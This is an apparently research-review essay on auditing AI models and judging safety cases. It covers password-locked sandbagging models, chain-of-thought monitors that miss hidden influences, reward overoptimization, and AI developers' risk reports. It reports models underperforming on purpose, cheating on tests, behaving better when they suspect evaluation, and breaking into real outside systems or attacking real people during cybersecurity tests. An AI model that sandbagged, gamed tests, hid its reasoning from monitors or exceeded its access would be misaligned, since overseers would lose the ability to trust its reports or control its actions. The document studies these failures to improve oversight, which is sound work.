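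After the first round, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the worst offender. They were right about one model in five in that round and two in five in the next. The thresholds for winning may have led them to exaggerate their probabilities. Yew was the small model they had been using as their trusted comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

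Cedar escaped detection because the first team had trained it to reproduce a weaker model's word-by-word probabilities unless a password came before its instructions. Its mistakes therefore looked like a weak model's genuine mistakes, and reading more transcripts did not help. This is close to the situation in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, where two models give the same answers in every test. In a trial game with cruder models, auditors using only transcripts and prompts had caught one of two sandbaggers without accusing any of the three harmless models. Those sandbaggers had learned from a model instructed to do badly, so some of their errors were obviously intentional.

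The most successful method was to train a suspect model on one correct answer from the test in question. If its score on the whole test then jumped, it had probably been scoring below its ability. After this training, Cedar scored even higher than it did with the password. The auditors did not have time to try the method on the hacking test, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

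Training sometimes improved harmless models too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, which kept it under suspicion, and the trusted comparison model also gained on one set of reasoning questions. Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Similarly, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues could get clean answers from a model without learning whether it had a backdoor.

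In the success with training, too, the worst that theory allows did not happen. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown that an attacker can build a network that doesn't change at all under further training by the standard method, but the first team in the game did not build one. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for reasons of its own. Such a model might perform well whenever it detected training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

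### Whether the tools missed the same cases

The two faulty models in the AISI game had different weaknesses, which gives some idea of how the methods overlap. The table includes results obtained after the game, when the auditors knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Frequent |
| Trying different prompts | Missed | Some suspicion | Frequent |
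| Probes for deception | Strong signal | Missed | Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one answer from the same test | Caught | Caught, after the game | Some |
| Training on answers from other tests | Caught | Missed | Some |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Missed | Missed | None seen |

Reading transcripts and changing prompts failed together on Cedar, as one might expect, since both depend on what a model writes. The probes, which read its internal activity, gave high scores for Cedar on many tests. White-box access should help in a case like this, and it did produce the right evidence. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors couldn't tell how far to trust them, so they largely ignored the one method that was right about Cedar. The probes could catch faults that the other methods missed, but to make use of them the auditors also needed a way to decide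 which tool to believe when the tools disagreed.

*AuditBench* shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Petri did slightly worse than chat overall, but it helped the agent identify the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. For the models that put animal welfare ahead of users' requests, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat. All the white-box tools failed on the models that flatter Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had two of these models write the user's next message, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

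So a portfolio of tools would have caught more than any single tool, as Nanda argues. But the gain would have been smallest on the hardest type of model in *AuditBench*, where it was most needed. Nearly every tool did about as well as chat or worse on that type, as one would expect if its faults were harder to find by any method. The agent also had only one extra tool at a time. Giving it all of them together might not have combined their strengths, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that a noisy tool could distract it from faults it would otherwise have found.

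### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour works only if the text reveals what matters. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported testing this by giving models questions that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. A model that answered correctly had presumably used the clue, but models often didn't mention doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the clue 60% of the time when the clue was somebody's opinion, but never when it was code for marking the answer.

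METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and got the same result, but disputed what follows from it. METR first pointed out that the test's design was flawed because the questions were multiple choice, so a model could be right by luck. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a second try, without clues, at 52 questions it had got wrong, the model got 16 right.

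METR also thought the clues were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its reasoning needn't mention the clue. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, many of which took some work to solve. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and METR used only those that a model had failed to solve in ten attempts.

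Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. It then gave the reasoning to a second model that hadn't seen the clue and asked whether the first had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well when the clue was easy and the reasoning didn't mention it, presumably because that reasoning didn't contain a real solution either.

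A false-alarm rate of 3.8% is low in an experiment where clue use is common, but it could be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one run in a thousand involved misbehaviour, then in 100,000 runs a detector with METR's error rates would catch about 99 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 39 would be genuine. A company might still find the detector useful if it could check the alarms cheaply.

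The setting was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a strange prompt that pressed models to use them. This probably made the reasoning easier to recognise. The runs without clues involved different, easier problems. However, professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their use of clues and never defeated the detector.

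Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that leaves out a clue is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In some of the models studied, more than half of the explanations that failed the clue test counted as faithful on other measures. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly argues that practical work rarely needs full faithfulness, as long as a monitor can identify the behaviour that matters, such as causing harm. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about explanations, this justifies using a monitor only for behaviour on which somebody has measured it.

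Newer measurements are less encouraging for subtle influences. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, asked models to diagnose thyroid disease from patients' records, then removed one detail at a time and asked again. Suppose a model is right in 50% of attempts when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then at least

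(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

of its right answers depended on that detail, though nobody can say which ones. If the written reasoning used the detail in fewer than 20% of those answers, it must have concealed some of the influence.

In one model with 8 billion parameters, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never used either detail. The model had less than a 1% chance of giving these diagnoses without writing anything, so the reasoning can't have been a justification for an answer it already had. Most of the influence also came before the model reached an answer. When Bürger and colleagues inserted the detail only after that point, the effect was 7% of its usual size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

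The two findings can be reconciled. To use one of METR's harder clues, a model has to work through several steps about the clue itself, and those steps appear in the text. A patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without being the subject of any of them. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable only when a model must spend enough consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. METR had already warned that a model might let a job applicant's sex or race affect its judgement without any sign in the text. A monitor may therefore provide fairly good evidence about elaborate sabotage but poor evidence about bias.

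Bürger and colleagues studied models with at most 31 billion parameters. Their score does not penalize false alarms, so a model that listed every detail in the record as one it had relied on would get full marks.

### Optimising a learned reward

Skalse and Abate proved that a small mistake about how a person chooses can lead an observer to infer a reward function very different from the true one. Experiments on learned rewards show what happens when a system optimizes a slightly wrong reward more and more strongly. Chatbot developers face this problem because they often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train the chatbot to score well on it.

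This is hard to study because nobody has a formula for what people really want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models to imitate the gold one, optimised a language model against the imitations, and scored the results with both. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the imitation's score kept rising.

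The fall can happen without an attacker, even when the reward model is rarely wrong. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one answer in a thousand and is accurate about the rest. If someone generates ten answers and picks the one with the highest score, there is about a 1% chance that the ten include an overrated answer. With a thousand answers, the chance is about 63%, and the overrated answer will probably be picked.

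Researchers have fitted a curve to the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved the language model's outputs from where they began, then the gain in the gold score is roughly

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain is greatest at *d*\* = exp(α/β − 1). At *k* times that distance it is *k*(1 − log *k*) times its greatest value, whatever α and β are. Going twice as far as the best point therefore keeps only 61% of the gain, and going about 2.7 times as far loses all of it.

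The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. Correcting for a tendency towards longer answers didn't remove the problem. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), combining several reward models or using deliberately pessimistic scores helps, since both make an overrated answer less likely to get the highest score.

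In Skalse and Abate's worst case, the inferred reward ranks policies in nearly the opposite order to the true one. The early part of the curve is more encouraging, because the imperfect reward improved the model for a while. The later part is closer to the worst case. How much a proof about imperfect rewards should worry a developer therefore depends partly on how hard the developer intends to optimise.

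A developer also has to know when to stop optimising. The researchers could see when the gold score started to fall, but outside the experiments someone has to keep collecting fresh human judgements. If people can easily get those judgements wrong, the developer will miss the turning point. The gold score also comes from a model, so the experiments measure the distance between two models rather than between a model and what people want.

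### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

All of the auditing results depend on the assumption that a planted fault is about as hard to find as one that arose by itself. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Then they tried four white-box tools on the models.

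The tools' success at revealing a quirk depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Researchers usually train a finished model further on examples of the quirk, alone or mixed with other data. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers instead added them to the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. They were generally much harder to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on planted faults as a test of interpretability tools. Their models had only about a billion parameters, but nothing suggests that the problem would disappear in larger ones.

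More realistic models aren't always harder to audit, so published hit rates aren't necessarily too high. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three medical biases in versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then audited 163 of these models. A white-box tool revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the bias about women in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. The agent did best without white-box tools when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, so some of the faults it found were more or less stated in the model's output.

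The AISI game could also make underperformance look either harder or easier to counter than it would be in other models. The first team trained its models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about it in writing. A model that did have to might reveal in its reasoning that it was underperforming. But it might also resist training on a single correct answer, which drew out the full abilities of both Cedar and Oak.

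Researchers can sometimes score natural faults that they didn't plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that argued for the same answer to logically contradictory questions on standard benchmarks. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. Models trained to reason at length did this less often than others, but still did it sometimes, so unfaithful reasoning can occur without artificial clues. The method finds only faults that produce a contradiction.

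These experiments also cover few different faults. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and the 163 medical models have only three biases among them. Even if a tool found all 14 behaviours, and they were a random sample of the faults that matter, its true hit rate could still be as low as 81% at 95% confidence, because 0.81¹⁴ is about 5%. Showing a hit rate of at least 99% at the same confidence would take 299 different faults and no misses. The behaviours aren't a random sample, since researchers chose ones they could describe, train into a model and recognise afterwards.

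That last restriction matters most for the two undetectable models in the earlier example of a hundred. Researchers can learn something about the limits of today's tools by planting a fault the tools miss, as they did with Cedar, but they can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of. Every hit rate in this section therefore covers only faults that somebody already knew about and doesn't include the chance that a model has some other kind.

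The same problem affects faults that turn up during ordinary testing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model that was given a hacking task that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI counts cheating attempts with an automated monitor, and estimated how many the monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already found. It treats its counts as a lower bound, because cheating that neither the staff nor the monitor had noticed would not appear in the count or the estimate.

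## What reviewers could conclude about deployed models

When a company releases a model, nobody has a list of its faults to check the test results against, so the company has to argue from the evidence it has, and outsiders have to judge the argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reader can see what would follow if one of them were false. The stated use matters because a case for letting a model answer customers' questions doesn't cover letting it write its maker's security software.

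AI companies have only recently begun to publish anything like this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 the company's report on such risks had grown to 186 pages.

### Anthropic's argument

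Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had in mid-July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The misalignment section is about whether such a model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It covers eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code to help future models, and copying the model's own weights to outside computers.

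Anthropic sorts misalignment into three types. Some is already known. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing in so many situations that testing ought to reveal it, or context-dependent, appearing in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. The total risk is then

risk = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*,

where the sum runs over the three types, *p* is the probability that the type exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this an accounting identity in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. It is true by definition, but nobody knows how to measure the terms. Anthropic instead argues for eight claims about them.

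| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The faults seen so far look like overeager attempts to finish a task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models showed none, and models trained to be misaligned gave themselves away |
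| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence; a model would also have to get many steps right |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would catch one |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Little; Anthropic relies more on Claim 3 |
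| 7. The list of routes is sufficient | Staff looked for other serious routes |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would want to |

Claim 1 matters more than its place in the list suggests. Much of the other evidence is that Anthropic looked for something and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if models can't hide it. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

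Suppose a developer has three arguments that a model is safe, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if half of each argument's chance of failure comes from the possibility that the model is good at hiding things, the chance that all three are wrong is about 5%, fifty times as high.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he is sceptical of the evidence, because Anthropic measured covert capabilities with tests, and a model that had them might use them to do badly on those tests. He rejects Claim 6, because if nobody has noticed pervasive misalignment, nobody is likely to have mitigated it. He also doubts that we can learn much about a ninth route from safeguards designed for eight others.

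Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low". In the *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Mythos 5.1, it attributed this choice to "increased uncertainty" after it learned how its models had behaved in some cybersecurity tests.

### METR's objections

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess in October that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

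METR agreed for different reasons, though, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm is low risk even if it is misaligned and its safeguards are weak, but reviewers should reassess that risk if the model becomes more capable.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is compatible with a low rating, because a misaligned model may be too weak to do much damage. But it means METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting an important part of the argument, which was meant to show that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

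METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the methods give a low risk rating to every safe model and to 80% of the dangerous ones. A low rating then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%.

METR's last objection was about monitoring, on which Claim 5 depends. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

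When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

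That last piece of evidence now looks a little weaker. In January 2026, before that review, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August or early September. METR's statement was correct because the break-in didn't happen in public use, but a serious incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

### Which gaps a theorem can excuse

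The shared-limit reply can excuse a gap in a safety case only if no available method could have closed it, and several of the gaps here had ordinary causes.

| Gap | Where it comes from | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out a model that recognises tests | A theoretical limit on black-box methods | White-box evidence; tests that look more like real use |
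| A list of dangerous routes may leave one out | Partly theoretical, since no search proves the list complete | Safeguards that don't depend on the route |
| Nobody has properly estimated how suspicion of tests changes behaviour | Work not done | Repeating tests with the suspicion raised or lowered |
| The first search for break-ins missed some records | Work not done | A wider search |
| Monitoring is weaker than it looked | Mostly work not done | Repairs, then trials with planted misbehaviour |
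| Tests of ability have become too easy | Work not done | Harder tests |

Santos-Grueiro's theoretical limit, in the first row, would be a fair reply to someone who wanted Anthropic to replace its behavioural tests with a rival's, but it would not address METR's question of whether a model was safe.

The search for break-ins is the clearest case of work left undone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and gave them real access. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. To save time, it had an AI agent decide where to look, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set,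 which included the fourth break-in, while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. That is much better evidence, and no theorem had prevented anyone from collecting it earlier. It still doesn't show that the search catches nearly all such incidents. Even if the four were a random sample, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them from similar searches.

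Nobody yet knows how to close some of the gaps in the evidence. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Every company has this problem, which is a reason not to blame Anthropic in particular. The science is immature and can improve, but until it does, reviewers will lack this evidence.

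### When the model suspects a test

In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. Some test results were much better than before. Help Net Security reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

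Mythos 5.2 also mentioned suspecting a test more often than other recent Claude models. AISI tested a version of it before release, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If a model often suspects a test during testing, the results understate its misbehaviour only if it is less suspicious in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, the testers will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of cases. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, the true rate there is also 0.4%, and the tests were accurate. If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary cases, the true rate is 9%, more than twenty times what the testers saw.

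Testers could concentrate on the cases where the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested, but only 40 of 1,000 tests would qualify. If the model behaved well in all 40, the testers could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it isn't suspicious. With 1,000 such cases, the figure would be 0.3%. The model might also have been suspicious in some of the 40 without writing it down.

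A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. To find cases where models did act on it, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimated what difference this made. In those transcripts, the model may have made only harmless changes, such as giving a more careful explanation, or it may have decided not to cheat because someone was watching.

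A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large, and that measuring it isn't especially difficult. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour had this effect on how often the models cheated:

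| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 seemed almost completely honest on most of the other tempting tasks. But it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, a model that cheated three times as often on the tempting tasks. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the table covers only one task. Even so, these results are a reason to be careful in interpreting the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests, which could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

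Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

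Reviewers should therefore give bad behaviour in tests more weight than good behaviour. Bad behaviour is still evidence of a fault even if the model thought it was in a simulation, because a model that makes that mistake in deployment can do real damage. Good behaviour is weaker evidence than it used to be. Mowshowitz points out in his commentary on the risk report that evaluation awareness undermines an alignment assessment much more if the model really is dangerous, because a dangerous model has something to hide.

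### Relying on something other than weakness

Limited capability has been part of the case from the start. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on what Claude Opus 4 couldn't do. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing a model's goals, but it weakens as models become more capable. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

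The evidence that models are weak is also becoming less reliable. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The same problem had already affected Anthropic's argument that models couldn't yet automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 version relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR reviewed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Harder tests would help only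 if the models try, because a model that could sandbag as well as Cedar did in AISI's game would look weak in those tests too.

Monitoring is the obvious replacement, because it can work whatever a model's goals are. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to do serious harm. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it will catch at least one of twenty attempts about 99% of the time. If one attempt is enough to do the harm, the chance of catching it is 20%. And if the monitor can't recognise the method at all, more attempts don't improve the chance of detection, which is the shared blind spot again. The company also has to notice in time. Finding a break-in half a year later may be soon enough to correct some sabotaged research, but it is too late if the model has copied itself elsewhere.

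Developers can partly measure how well a monitor works by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitor catches, including attempts by people who know how it works. Such trials would make the safety argument depend less on the model being too weak to evade the monitor, though a more capable model might still find a method that the people in the trial didn't.

Direct evidence that a model is aligned would be even better, but METR found this part of the case weakest. White-box methods already detect suspicion in models, even in some cases where the models don't write it down, but these methods can't yet show that a model has no dangerous aims.

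The remaining option is to restrict what the model may do, so that less has to be claimed about it. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. But its report treats catastrophic harm as less likely from outside use than from use inside the company, where models work on safety research and on the code for their successors. A restriction that reduced the internal risk would have to keep the model away from some of the work Anthropic most wants it to do.

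## How other fields worked under impossibility results

Antivirus developers, database operators and aircraft builders have worked under impossibility results for decades, and physicists have argued about one of theirs since the 1930s. In most of these cases, the result led people to a different task that served them nearly as well. But the builders of aircraft software still can't show what they originally wanted to.

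### Computer viruses

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, wrote an experimental computer virus in about eight hours of work. In each of five trials on a Unix system, it gave him full control in under an hour, once in under five minutes. In response, the administrators banned further security experiments. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. He proves that no detector can always tell viruses from other programs.

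The proof uses the same trick as the earlier program that would open a safe only if a rulebook certified it. A program can run the detector on itself and infect other files only if the detector classifies it as not a virus.

Cohen suggested that users might accept an imperfect detector, with some false alarms and missed viruses, if it caught a large number of viruses. Any particular virus is detectable. One of his example viruses put the number 1234567 on the first line of every program it infected, so a scanner could refuse to run programs that began that way. But an attacker who knew this could evade the scanner by changing the number to 123456.

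The only policy Cohen could prove safe was isolation, in which users share nothing. He thought this was unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. A less strict policy would track where information came from and block whatever looked risky. But exact tracking takes too much computation, so the system has to err on the side of caution and tends to block more and more sharing.

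A virus detector can avoid all false alarms by passing every program, or catch every virus by flagging every program. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains that antivirus companies look for an acceptable point between these extremes. They can also block harmful actions with runtime monitors. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't work perfectly, but someone would have to define "harmful" without ruling out useful behaviour.

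Antivirus products work well enough for most people. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and lowered the awards of those with many false alarms. According to a user's summary in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of 400 threats and raised no false alarms.

About four threats in 400 still got through. Even a product that blocked all 400 might miss up to 0.75% of similar threats, at 95% confidence. The test is also weak evidence of how well a product would stop an attacker who buys it and adjusts a new virus until it passes. Organisations that can't accept this risk can isolate their most important computers, as Cohen said military systems of his time largely did.

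### Agreement among computers

A bank may keep its accounts on several computers. When a customer transfers money, either all of them must record the transfer or all must discard it. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements for such problems. Every working computer must eventually decide (termination), they must all make the same decision (agreement), and one of them must have proposed that decision (validity).

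Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer might stop without warning. They assumed that every message arrives eventually, but that it may take any length of time. The computers follow fixed rules and have no synchronised clocks, so they can't tell whether a silent computer has stopped or is just slow. The proof has three steps:

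1. Some starting position leaves the outcome open. If none did, the computers' initial proposals would always settle it. Changing those proposals one computer at a time, from a set that leads to "yes" to a set that leads to "no", would at some point reverse the outcome by changing a single computer's proposal. But if that computer stops before sending anything, the others don't know what it proposed and must decide the same way in both cases.
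2. From any open position, the messages can arrive in an order that leads to another open position. This is possible even if the message that has waited longest has to be among them.
3. Repeating the second step forever delivers every message, but the computers never decide.

No computer fails in this endless sequence. The sequence is possible because any one of them could fail, so the others must be ready to decide without it. Fischer and colleagues show that a decision is always possible if most of the computers are working and none fails after the protocol starts.

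They also said that their theorem didn't make the problem unsolvable in practice. They recommended more realistic assumptions about timing, or weaker demands, such as termination with probability 1. In 1983, Michael Ben-Or had already published a protocol that met this weaker demand by having the computers sometimes choose at random. In a simplified version, three undecided computers each toss a coin every round and stop if all three match, which happens a quarter of the time. They could keep tossing forever, but the chance that they are still undecided after 50 rounds is 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million.

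In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer studied partial synchrony, a weaker assumption about timing. For example, messages may be very late at first, but after some unknown moment they arrive within a fixed time. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol, which many databases use in some form, can reach decisions when messages arrive on time. A decision needs the support of a majority of the computers, and any two majorities share at least one computer. This overlap, together with rules about how the shared computer treats earlier proposals, prevents conflicting decisions however late the messages are.

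Paxos always keeps agreement but doesn't guarantee termination. Two computers could keep interrupting each other with new proposals, so engineers usually have the computers elect a leader and use time limits to decide when to replace it. A bank can normally tolerate an occasional delay, which its staff will notice, but two different records of the same account would be much worse. Still, anyone who could control the timing of the messages could keep the bank waiting, and systems in which computers may send false messages need other protocols.

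Lynch discussed the value of impossibility theorems in a 1989 paper, which uvdn7 quotes in *What good are impossibility results*. She thought developers who carried on after an impossibility proof weren't necessarily being stubborn, because they often had "some flexibility in their goals".

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft designers have much less flexibility. Their target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't too strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

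The obstacle, as in the earlier calculation for 99% confidence, is simple statistics. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

exp(−λ*t*).

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software that failed exactly once per billion hours on average would have a 37% chance of passing a test of that length, so passing wouldn't be very convincing. To be even 95% confident that the rate is lower, engineers would need

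*t* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours,

or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a successful test. After 1,000 hours without a failure, that person should give the software an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To conclude from the same test that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an engineer would essentially have to believe this beforehand.

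Engineers have other kinds of evidence, but each has limits. Finding and fixing faults improves software, but the worst faults tend to appear first, so progress slows. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

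Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on readings from a faulty sensor, largely as its designers had specified.

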